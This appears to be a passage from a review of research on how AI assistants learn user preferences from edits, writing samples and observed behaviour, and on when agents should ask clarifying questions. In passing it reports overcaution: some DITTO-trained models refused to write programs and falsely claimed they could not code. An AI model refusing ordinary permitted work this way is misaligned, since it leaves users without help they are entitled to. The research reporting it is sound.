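A model can read too much into a human edit. In one example, a participant shortened a dry summary of NotebookLM, a Google research tool, for the children's program. From this one edit, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences, including consistent use of the present tense and a lack of figurative language, though the participant may just have wanted a shorter text. The original summary had no figurative language either, and the participant had simply not added any. The prompt encouraged this mistake by asking the model to infer preferences from changes the user had "made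 (or not made)".

Gröner and Chiou also checked whether the amount of editing reflects what people think of a draft. Before editing, participants rated how well each summary suited its audience. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.37) with how similar in meaning the draft was to the edited version, so similarity accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with edit distance was no stronger (−0.32). An assistant that minimizes editing is therefore using a rather poor measure of whether people like its drafts.

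Part of the problem is that edit distance compares wording. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a model write two haikus about hot dogs and one plain sentence. The two haikus were 17 edits apart, but one was 16 edits from the plain sentence. By this measure, a user who wanted a haiku would seem better served by the sentence than by a different haiku.

### Three ways to train on an edit

Fine-tuning becomes more practical when a company has edits from many users, or many edits from one. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that developers can use the same edit as three kinds of training data:

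- **Supervision.** The edited text is an example to imitate, so the model learns to produce texts like it.
- **Preference.** The user likes the edited text better than the draft, so the model learns to make the first more likely relative to the second. The researchers use a standard method for this, direct preference optimization (DPO).
- **Cost.** The edit distance measures how bad the draft was, so the model learns by reinforcement learning to write drafts that need less editing.

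Supervised training on the edited text makes the strongest assumption, that the text is close to the best possible answer, while preference training assumes only that it is better than the draft. When a person pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the corrected motion can likewise be interpreted as close to the best possible or only as better than the original.

To analyze these methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. They suppose that

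q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here x is the request, and q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user turns draft y into y′. The ideal model, π*, balances reducing the user's editing against staying close to the original model, and π*(y | x) is the probability that it would write y. By the equation, if the ideal model is three times as likely to write y′ as y, the user is three times as likely to change y into y′ as y′ into y. So developers can treat each edit as a choice between two texts under the exponential choice rule.

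The researchers also assume that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the best response. They prove that editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's responses and the ideal ones. The gap at least halves if γ is 0.5, but as much as 95% of it may remain if γ is 0.05, and a model that imitates the edited texts will have the same remaining gap. More data of the same kind does not remove this error from the guarantee for supervision. The guarantee for preference training does not depend on γ, but it requires data that cover a wide enough range of responses. Learning from how much users edit works best when the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the original model already writes good responses fairly often.

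Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on tasks adapted from PRELUDE, again with a language model as the user. The training data came from either a "strong" user, who edited for every hidden preference, or a "weak" one, who edited for only some of them each time. They also tried two combinations. One trains a single model on supervision and preference together. The other trains several models separately and, during use, gradually shifts toward using the one whose drafts need the least editing. The final test always used a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length, which can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

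| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervision worked much better for summaries when the training edits came from the strong user. It barely helped when they came from the weak user. DPO did better than supervision on the weak user's edits, but for summaries with the strong user's edits it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to produce repetitive text, which the researchers had to trim.

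The combined model was best for summaries but had no advantage for emails. Choosing among models was never the best method but never far behind, so it is a reasonable option when developers don't know how thoroughly their users edit. The participants in Gröner and Chiou's study often just cut sentences, so they seem closer to the weak user than to the strong one.

Human editing may also violate the equation, which allows for users who are reluctant to edit only if they are equally reluctant in both directions. Deleting a sentence is easier than writing one, so a user who finds a long and a short version equally good might cut the long one 20% of the time and expand the short one 2% of the time. According to the equation, the ideal model would then be ten times as likely to write the short version. A model trained on this user's edits could learn a strong preference for brevity that the user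 does not have. Misra and colleagues did not test their methods with people.

### Edits based on information the model lacked

Edits can also teach a model to make things up. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 30,000 medical visits in which an AI system drafted notes and clinicians edited them. The paper estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain information that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might add a test result that arrived later. The addition is correct, but a model trained to imitate it learns to invent test results.

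Real edits of this kind are not public, so the researchers simulated them. They had GPT-5.5 revise drafts of hospital discharge summaries to match what the patients' clinicians had written, then fine-tuned three small models on the results. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer in content to the clinicians', but also increased unsupported information. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

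Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this while keeping much of the improvement. In a small check, nurse practitioners compared summaries written before and after training for ten patients. After training on all the edits, the summaries were less well supported by the patient's records for eight patients, whereas after training on the filtered edits, they were at least as well supported for nine.

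Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's personal taste, but these were harder to identify. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts' majority view on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts themselves were unanimous in only 16. For two of the three models, removing the supposedly personal edits also lost some of the gains in content, so some of those edits were probably improvements that other clinicians would have wanted too.

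## Samples of a user's own writing

A text that someone wrote without an assistant avoids the anchoring to a model's draft that affects edits. In the reward-rational choice model, it is a demonstration, chosen from everything the person could have written. That choice set is far larger than ten templates, so even one text can be strong evidence, but it is difficult to work out what the text is evidence of.

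A single writing sample mixes personal style with register, which depends on the situation, and genre, which depends on the kind of text. Linguists separate the three, as Baumler and colleagues note. Suppose an assistant's only sample is an email to a landlord about a broken boiler, with three short, formal sentences and a deadline. The writer may like short sentences, or the subject may have needed only three. The formality may be for the landlord's benefit, and the deadline may be a habit from work.

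One way to remove the effect of the topic is to look at what other people wrote about it. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) describes a system in which a language model compares a user's text with other people's texts about the same item and lists the differences in style. If everyone who wrote about the item used short sentences, the user's short sentences are weak evidence of taste. This method needs other people's texts on the same subject, which aren't available for something like a tenant's email about a boiler. PROSE, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues developed at Apple in 2025, compares the user's samples with one another instead.

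### Refining a description by writing from it

PROSE and CIPHER both infer a preference description to guide later texts, but CIPHER does so in one step, without testing whether the description leads to the right kind of text. Even an accurate description can fail this test. In Gröner and Chiou's study, GPT-4o correctly inferred that a participant had shortened a summary significantly, but the description did not give either version's length, and later summaries got no shorter.

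PROSE tests its description of a user's preferences by writing from it, a process called iterative refinement. It first retrieves up to three of the user's earlier texts for similar tasks and merges the preferences it inferred from them into one description. The model then attempts the user's latest task with this description in its prompt and compares the result with what the user wrote. If the two differ, the model changes the description as little as possible and tries again. The process stops when the texts match, when the description no longer changes, or after five rounds.

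One simulated user in the experiments wanted a third-person narrative, rhetorical questions, some words in capitals, and the style of a tweet. PROSE began with no description of these preferences. After its first attempt, it inferred that the user liked rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, concise writing, symbols or emojis, and a focus on emotional impact. The second revision added hashtags. The third limited them to one or two and reduced the emojis, and the fifth added "&" for brevity. The final description didn't mention tweets, but a text that followed it would look rather like a tweet. The description left out the third-person narrative and kept the focus on emotional impact, which the user had not asked for.

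### Checking the description against other samples

Refinement fits the description to one text, so any feature of that text can end up in the description. PROSE inferred from particular examples that one user wanted metric prefixes and that another wanted personal details about characters.

The second step, consistency verification, is meant to remove such mistakes. The model splits every version of the description into parts and scores each part against each of the user's relevant earlier texts. A score of +2 means the text strongly confirms the preference, −2 means it strongly contradicts it, and 0 means it does neither. PROSE averages each part's scores and drops any part whose average is below a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model.

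Suppose PROSE has three earlier texts by the user who likes tweets, and the threshold is 0.5. The scores might be as follows.

| Part of the description | Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use hashtags | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | Keep |
| Capitalize for emphasis | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | Keep |
| Be concise and direct | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | Drop |
| Use rhetorical questions sparingly | −1, 0, −1 | −0.67 | Drop |

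These scores are invented, but PROSE did drop the last two parts in one run. The last part was half right. The user did want rhetorical questions, but wanted many of them, so the word "sparingly" made the whole part fail.

A simple calculation shows why this step guards against over-inference. Suppose a text could have any of 50 features, and the user likes five of them. Each feature they like appears in 90% of their texts, and each of the others appears in 20% because of the topic or by chance. A single text will then have about 4.5 features the user likes and nine accidental ones, so about two-thirds of a description that lists them all will be wrong. If PROSE keeps only the features that also appear in three other texts, it will keep about 3.3 of the features the user likes and, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the accidental ones.

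The calculation assumes that accidental features vary from text to text. If they don't, the check may confirm a preference the user doesn't have. PROSE inferred from summaries of forum posts that a user liked to "highlight internal conflict". The researchers judged this incorrect but related to the subject of many of the posts, so more summaries of similar posts would probably have supported it. The check also can't help with a user's first sample, because there is nothing to compare it with.

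### The PLUME benchmark

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME, a benchmark they adapted from PRELUDE. GPT-4o plays nine users, five who summarize articles and four who write emails. The researchers found that many of PRELUDE's preferences, such as "clear", described what a model does anyway, and that four of its five sets of summary preferences included brevity. In PLUME, each user has four preferences that are more distinctive. One user wants emails that are blatantly sarcastic, full of hyperbole, informal and in the third person. The assistant sees five samples from each user, all written from scratch.

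PLUME also replaces edit distance with the average of GPT-4o's ratings, from −2 to +2, of how clearly a text shows each of the user's true preferences.

To compare the two measures, the researchers had assistants write using every possible subset of a user's true preferences. A good measure should give better scores to assistants with more complete descriptions. The table shows how each measure correlated with GPT-4o's judgment of how similar the assistant's description was to the full set. For edit distance, where lower is better, the ideal correlation is −1.

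| Measure of the text | PRELUDE | PLUME |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.39 | −0.11 |
| Average rating for each preference | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Edit distance had a correlation of −0.43 on PRELUDE and 0.01 on PLUME with PRELUDE's own measure of whether a description is correct. Edit distance therefore has almost no value when the user writes independently, since two people can follow the same preferences in completely different words.

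The correlation of 0.73 does not show whether the ratings would detect over-inference, where a description includes a preference the user doesn't have. The descriptions in this comparison left out true preferences but never included false ones.

### How much PROSE improved the writing

The table gives average ratings over both tasks and four language models. The last column rescales them so that an assistant with no information about the user scores 0% and one given the user's true preferences scores 100%.

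| Method | Average rating | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| No information | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| Samples in the prompt | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and samples together | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preferences known | 1.83 | 100% |

The reported 33% gain over CIPHER is the difference between 40% and 73% on this scale. About 21 of the 33 points came from better-worded prompts, and the other 12 came from the two new steps.

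The researchers also removed parts of PROSE to see what each contributed. Showing the model its own attempt beside the user's text added 3.8 points, allowing several revisions added 7.8, and writing a new attempt after each revision added 3.2. Consistency verification added only 1.7. Judging by the logs, this may be because many of the preferences it removed described what the model would do anyway, and others concerned a single article, so they had no effect when the model wrote about something else. The researchers acknowledge that their measures do not detect irrelevant preferences well. Verification may therefore help by more than 1.7 points for a user who reads the description, or whose next article covers the subject of one of those preferences, such as metric prefixes.

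PROSE improved the writing much more than it improved the descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 4 for similarity to the true preferences, its descriptions averaged 1.49, while those from the better version of CIPHER averaged 1.46. Both scores fall between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar".

Putting the samples directly in the prompt worked better than PROSE on average, though PROSE was slightly ahead when GPT-4o did the writing. Samples worked best for overall form, such as that of a tweet, which PROSE tended to break down into hashtags and emojis. PROSE was better at tone, such as sharp criticism. Combining the two scored about 4 points higher than samples alone on average, and 9 points higher with GPT-4o.

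Sixteen people also compared some of the texts. They preferred the combined method to samples alone in 69% of comparisons and to CIPHER in 92%. But the texts were written for the simulated users, so we don't yet know whether PROSE can learn a real person's style. Its gains may well be smaller with real users, whose styles are less consistent.

### Training on the samples

A third option is to train the model on the samples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that assumes the user prefers their own text to anything the model would write for the same task.

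DITTO first gives the model a little ordinary training on the user's samples, then has it write several texts for each task. DITTO pairs each of these texts with the user's own and treats the user's as better. Seven samples with ten attempts at each give 70 comparisons, none of which the user has to judge. The model trains on these comparisons with DPO, writes new attempts, and repeats the process. Some comparisons also rank the model's newer attempts above its older ones, on the assumption that it is improving.

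Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers, with seven samples from each. GPT-4 judged which of two texts was closer to the writer's real work. A small model trained with DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods. Ordinary training on the same samples won 65%, and GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt won 59%.

They then recruited 16 people, who each supplied four emails and chose between texts for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, ordinary training 56%, and GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt 52%. When participants wrote their own prompts for GPT-4, its texts won only 47%, so they found it easier to show their style than to describe it. However, the emails were not all entirely their own writing, because participants could start from GPT-4's drafts, and they typically changed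 a little under half of the text.

One of the researchers also labeled 500 pairs of model-written texts to test whether choices could replace writing samples. Training on these choices did not work as well as giving DITTO four emails. The researchers think the texts were too far from what the labeler wanted, so choosing the better one in each pair revealed little about the labeler's preferences.

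DITTO makes a stronger assumption than preference training on edits, where the user has at least seen the draft they changed. Someone who writes an email in a hurry might well prefer the model's version, but DITTO will still teach the model to imitate the user's email.

### What the user can inspect and correct

The three methods give users very different amounts of control.

| What guides the assistant | What the user can inspect | How the user can correct it |
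|---|---|---|
| A description, as in PROSE | Each inferred preference | Delete or reword a line |
| Samples in the prompt | The samples, but not what the model infers from them | Remove or replace a sample |
| Training, as in DITTO | The samples and the resulting texts, but not what the model learned | Change the samples and train again |

If the assistant concludes from the boiler email that the user likes deadlines and writes this in a description, the user can delete that line. With samples in the prompt, the user would have to notice deadlines appearing in other emails, guess the cause, and remove the whole sample or add an instruction against deadlines. With DITTO, they would also have to retrain the model, which took about 15 minutes for seven samples. As a side effect of the training, some models trained with DITTO refused to write programs and replied that they had no idea how to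 code. Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by switching off the added training for unrelated tasks.

A readable description is still an imperfect guide to what the model will do. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the parts of PROSE's descriptions by length before merging them, performance fell by an average of 11%. A user who tidied up a description could make the model's writing worse without changing what the description means.

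Users can correct a description more easily if they can see the evidence for it. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a language model rate 20 people on a standard questionnaire about communication style, using their workplace messages and meeting transcripts. Each rating came with excerpts from the person's conversations. The excerpts helped participants find mistakes, but participants also changed some of their ratings of themselves. The excerpts may have reminded them how they really communicate, or the model's ratings may have swayed them. When the system found no evidence about a trait, it gave a rating that implied the person lacked it, which was an avoidable error.

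### Research assistants with real users

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, March 2026) tested a personalized research assistant, MyScholarQA, on both simulated users and real people. MyScholarQA infers a profile from papers a researcher chooses. The profile covers what the researcher knows and believes, how they do research and write, and whom they write for. The assistant then suggests ways to tailor its answer to a question, such as adding a section on a particular method, and writes a report that follows the suggestions the user accepts.

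MyScholarQA did very well in the simulated tests, where a language model judge found that 97% of the statements in its profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. Each brought five papers that they had written, wished they had written, found inspiring or needed for a project. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and results they judged. The remaining 27% included nine common kinds of error that the simulated tests had missed.

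Over a quarter of the complaints about profiles were about technical terms or details that didn't fit the person's field. Another 18% were about claims that described the person in general but applied to only some of their papers. PROSE's second step should catch this kind of over-inference. Another 13% were about field conventions, such as listing a paper's contributions. PROSE's check would miss these because they appear in every paper the person writes, but comparing the papers with other researchers' work could reveal them. Some statements were true of the papers but described things the person didn't care about.

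The language-model judges and the people also disagreed about whether personalization helped. The judges, which saw a simulated user's profile, preferred personalized suggestions to generic ones in over 90% of comparisons. In a pilot study with five people, participants liked personalized and generic suggestions about equally often, although all five preferred the personalized reports.

Balepur and colleagues then asked four language models to predict which outputs the 21 researchers had liked. There were two liked outputs for each disliked one, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that, even when given the same papers and context the researchers had seen. A judge can check whether a paper supports a statement, but that doesn't show whether the statement is true of the person or useful to them. Yet only two of 31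 papers on personalization at a major 2025 conference on language technology included studies with real users.

### Whether people want to read what they write

All these methods learn how a person writes, but assistants also use what they learn to decide how to write to that person, who may like to read something different. Shang and colleagues point out that someone may write long, rambling emails and want short replies from an AI system. Writing also depends on skill and effort in a way that reading does not. A person who writes simple sentences in a second language may enjoy reading elaborate ones, and someone who sends colleagues only bullet points may be saving time while making more work for the readers.

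In the MyScholarQA interviews, a quarter of the complaints about reports were requests for a different style or format, such as bullet points. Participants also asked for tables, code and interactive graphics. A profile based on research papers, which are mostly paragraphs, would be unlikely to predict these requests.

Experiments with chatbots give little support to the idea that people want replies in their own style. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept one style or adjusted its style to theirs after every message. Participants were 0.35 standard deviations less satisfied with the chatbot that imitated them. They also rated it as less adaptive, even though it stayed closer to their style over time. Brandt and Wang suspect that the shifts made it seem incoherent, so a chatbot that matched the user's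 general style and kept to it might have done better.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of how formal an assistant should be, which also had mixed results. In one, people who saw screenshots of a chatbot found a formal style more appropriate only when the chatbot asked about medical history. In another, people who could set the formality themselves chose, on average, a level between informal and moderately formal. With a working voice assistant, no style of reply was the overall favorite.

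Samples of a user's writing are much better evidence of how to draft an email in the user's name than of how to answer the user's questions. An assistant that does both could keep a separate description of the user's preferences for each task, and base the one for answering questions on which replies the user shortens, asks it to reformat or saves.

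## A few examples of past behavior, and when to ask

An assistant often has only two or three examples of what a user likes, and they usually fit several rules. Suppose a folder holds 40 reports, ten of which are one page long, and a user supplies three of the one-page reports as examples of what they like. The user may like only one-page reports or every report in the folder, and the examples fit both rules.

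### How the examples came about

If the user picked the examples from the reports they like, the narrower rule explains them much better. A user who likes only the ten one-page reports picks any given one of them with probability 1/10. A user who likes all 40 picks it with probability 1/40. Over three independent picks, the likelihoods multiply:

(1/10)³ / (1/40)³ = 4³ = 64

The examples therefore favor the narrower rule by 64 to 1, while a single report would favor it by only 4 to 1. Psychologists call this effect the size principle. Among rules that fit every example, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support, and its lead grows with each example.

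Now suppose the assistant opened three reports at random, all three were one page long, and the user said they liked each one. Both rules predict those answers with certainty, and the chance of picking three short reports is the same under either rule, so the ratio is 1 to 1. The answers still rule out some other rules, such as that the user likes only long reports.

The same principle applies to ranges. If a user picks three summaries they like, all between 100 and 200 words long, the picks favor "likes 100 to 200 words" over "likes 100 to 300 words" by about 8 to 1. Ten such picks favor it by about 1,000 to 1. But if the user's job required those ten summaries, an assistant that treats them as picks will become almost certain, without any evidence, that the user dislikes longer summaries.

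An assistant often doesn't know whether the user picked the examples. If there is an even chance that the user picked all three reports from those they like, the ratio is the average of 64 and 1, or 32.5 to 1. If the chance is one in ten, the ratio is still 7.3 to 1. A user who uploads three files and asks for more like them has almost certainly picked them, while the three newest files in a folder are probably there by accident. Coding agents must make a similar judgment when existing code conflicts with a written rule.

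People follow the size principle only some of the time. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that they followed it more often when they knew the examples came from the category in question, but even then not consistently.

### The cost of wrongly assuming that someone is teaching

A person who wants to teach chooses examples deliberately rather than picking at random from what they like. Someone who likes all 40 reports and wants to make that clear would include a long one. An assistant that assumes the user is teaching will therefore treat the lack of a long report as strong evidence that the user doesn't like all 40.

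*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. In its example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching the robot walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts from even odds and takes the person literally should raise its belief that grass is off limits to two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that grass is off limits.

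Milli and Dragan prove that treating ordinary behavior as teaching never gives a better result than taking a teacher literally, as long as the robot and the person want the same outcome. They first show that a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher adapts to what that robot will infer. They then show that when the person isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because it correctly assumes the person isn't teaching.

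They then tested both kinds of robot on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids in which tiles of some colors lost them points. Some knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. The robots had to infer which colors were safe. As the proof predicts, a robot made worse inferences when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they weren't. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

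One reason may be that people vary. The researchers' model of a teacher fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot was hardly affected. But that robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways. An assistant should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from what a user left out, even when the user chose the examples on purpose.

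### Three episodes in a simulated home

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether household agents can infer an unstated rule from three episodes of a user's behavior and apply it in a new scene. These agents can follow each action, so they have more evidence than a robot that sees only the final state of a room.

The benchmark covers 290 preferences. Of these, 75 are about how to carry out a single action, such as filling a glass halfway, and 135 are about placement and handling, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. The other 80 are about the order of tasks, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. The benchmark has 5,000 groups, each with three episodes, a new scene and a vague instruction. The episodes have no labels and may reflect several preferences at once, so the agent must also work out which one applies to the instruction.

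In one group, the rule is to put fruit on the bed:

- **First episode:** the user puts an orange and an apple on the bed and a DVD on a table.
- **Second episode:** a banana and an orange go on the bed, and a club sandwich goes on the countertop.
- **Third episode:** a strawberry goes on the bed, a pen on a table and a textbook in a bookshelf.

The DVD rules out "everything goes on the bed", and the sandwich rules out "food goes on the bed". The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. GPT-4.1 put the two fruits on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3, a much smaller model, over-inferred and put all three on the bed.

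The main experiments cover rules for placement and handling, and rules for ordering. Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the model planned directly from the episodes. In the second, it first stated the preference it had inferred, then planned. In the third, the researchers told it the correct preference. They measured error as the edit distance between the model's list of actions and the correct one. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, which read the episodes as text logs, so it could not make visual mistakes.

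| Condition | Placement and handling | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Planning directly | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| Stating the inferred preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Told the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |
| Average length of a correct plan | 15.80 | 35.87 |

For placement and handling, the model planned almost perfectly once it knew the preference, so nearly all of its error came from failing to infer the preference or use it. Stating the preference first removed about 60% of the error. For ordering rules, inference still mattered, but a large error remained even when the model knew the preference, because putting a long series of tasks in the right order was difficult in itself.

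The benefit of stating the preference is probably smaller than the table suggests, because in the second condition the model picked the preference from a list of every possible one, while the direct planner had no list and no instruction to think about preferences. Xu and colleagues partly tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched video. Telling the model to consider the user's preference without writing it down cut its error on placement and handling from 8.72 to 4.56, and having it write the preference down cut the error only slightly further, to 4.28. Writing it down helped more for ordering rules, where the error fell from 15.73 to 12.10.

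GPT-5.5 picked the right preference for 92% of placement and handling rules when it saw the episodes and 82% when it didn't. Common sense, the scene and the list of options were usually enough, so these rules are a weak test of learning about a particular user. Ordering rules are a better test, because the episodes raised accuracy on them from 19% to 78%.

Wrong picks are unlikely to explain all of the remaining error on placement and handling. To account for the difference between 2.41 and 0.14, each wrong pick would have to add about 30 edits, nearly twice the length of a typical correct plan. Some preferences scored as correct may have been only close to the right one.

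Preferences inferred from text also transferred better to new rooms. For ordering rules, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 87% when the new task took place in the same room as the episodes and 78% when it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 68% to 52%, perhaps because the model had partly learned the room's layout instead of the rule.

The "user" in these episodes was a program that always followed its rule. Real people forget, hurry and make exceptions, so three episodes of their behavior would be weaker evidence. The researchers also selected the relevant episodes for the agent, which would otherwise have to find them in a long history.

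### What a question is worth

Xu and colleagues present inference as a way to spare users a string of questions about whether to wash the apple, cut it or put it on the table. But a question can cost the user less than a wrong guess. The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if it gets an answer before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In terms of expected losses:

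value of a question = expected loss from acting now − expected loss from acting after the answer

The agent should ask if this value is greater than the cost of the question to the user.

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a user wants bullets instead of prose. The user would need ten minutes to fix the wrong format and one minute to answer a question. If the assistant acts now, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10, or two minutes. A reliable answer would remove that loss and takes only one minute, so the assistant should ask. The break-even point is 90% certainty. At 95%, the expected loss would be only half a minute, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

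How sure the assistant should be before it acts without asking depends on the stakes. Suppose a mistake would waste five hours, as an error in a mailing to hundreds of clients might. Even if the assistant is 99% sure, the expected loss is three minutes, so a one-minute question is worthwhile.

An agent has no reason to ask a question if no answer would change what it does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that includes such questions. For each hidden fact, software calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be if that fact stayed unknown. Some facts serve as controls because they leave the best plan unchanged.

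Answers can also be wrong. If the user in the bullets example describes their own preference correctly only 90% of the time, following the answer leads to the wrong format one time in ten. The question then takes one minute and saves one minute on average, so asking it just breaks even.

### What people say when a model asks

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether a language model could find out what people want by asking them. Each of the 388 participants said which online articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

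Some participants spent up to five minutes answering yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answering its open questions, or judging examples it invented. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the articles task, another group labeled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the answer the person chose.

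Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three tasks, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral question. For articles, GPT-4's questions also worked significantly better than labeling. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are mainly early evidence that the approach could work.

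The email task showed that stated preferences can be unreliable. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete case can reveal an exception that a person forgets when stating a general rule. In this task, predictions based on written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, though this may have been chance.

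### Agents that calculate whether to ask

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models do the calculation themselves. The model estimates how likely each possible preference is, generates possible answers to each candidate question, and estimates how well it could act after each answer. It then subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

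One task uses a version of the flight choices that Qiu and colleagues studied. The agent sees five of a user's past choices and can ask questions before predicting the next one. In other tasks, it shops online or plays a guessing game. A correct guess earns one point for an animal and ten for a medical diagnosis, so the agent has reason to ask more about the diagnosis. The researchers report that the method matched or beat the best simpler rule in 18 of 20 conditions. The simpler rules included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold. The table gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing game, after subtracting the penalty for its questions.

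| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The researchers had tuned the simpler rules separately for each penalty for asking a question, while the new method needed no tuning. But the new method did worse than the simpler rules when the penalty was high, and at the highest penalty it did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates, it should do at least as well as never asking on average, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. The researchers also found that the models' confidence predicted their accuracy poorly in medical diagnosis.

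The burden of a question is also hard to measure. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes messages from the agent and the user only for length beyond a set number of words. Neither method accounts for how much worse an interruption is when the user is in a meeting.

### How often agents ask

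*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which details to infer and which to ask about. It has 130 tasks on a simulated phone whose fictional owner, Jordan Avery, has a history of 3,051 events. In one task, the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow. The agent can identify the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask for the time and the number of people. A language model plays the user and answers only what the agent asks.

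The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but got every detail right in only 48% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details it could learn only from the user, while the others asked for 11% to 26%. Yet 23% to 40% of the agents' requests were unnecessary or repeated.

Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed, while others never noticed. One agent was asked to book a round trip but wasn't given dates, and it accepted the ones the app had filled in. Those dates were weaker evidence of what the user wanted than a default the user had kept, because the user had never seen them.

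More history did not help agents recognize what they still needed to ask. When given the full history instead of none, Qwen 3.8-27B asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of necessary details it asked for also fell, from 34% to 21%. Its reasoning often included the option of asking, followed by reasons to guess from past behavior instead.

The researchers also had agents look for missing details and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85% of the necessary details instead of 26%, and completed 54% of tasks instead of 39%. But it asked almost six times as often, and more than half of its requests were unnecessary. In 2025, *ADAPT* similarly found that a model prompted to write questions for its training data tended to write one even when no information was missing.

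iPrefBench leaves out the cases where deciding whether to ask is hardest. When a detail was meant to be inferable but the evidence was weak or mixed, the researchers changed the history to make the preference clear. In real histories, many details fall between the two categories, and the agent has to weigh its uncertainty against the cost of a question.

An answer may also be useful later. In the bullets example, an assistant that is 95% sure would save only half a minute by asking about one summary. If the answer would apply to ten summaries, and the assistant would otherwise repeat its mistake in all ten, asking would save five minutes.

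*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask questions of this kind. Its 20 simulated users had a total of 284 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which they mentioned only if asked. Each agent first helped a user with everyday tasks and could ask about anything. Later it had to act while the user was offline, for instance by accepting or declining an invitation.

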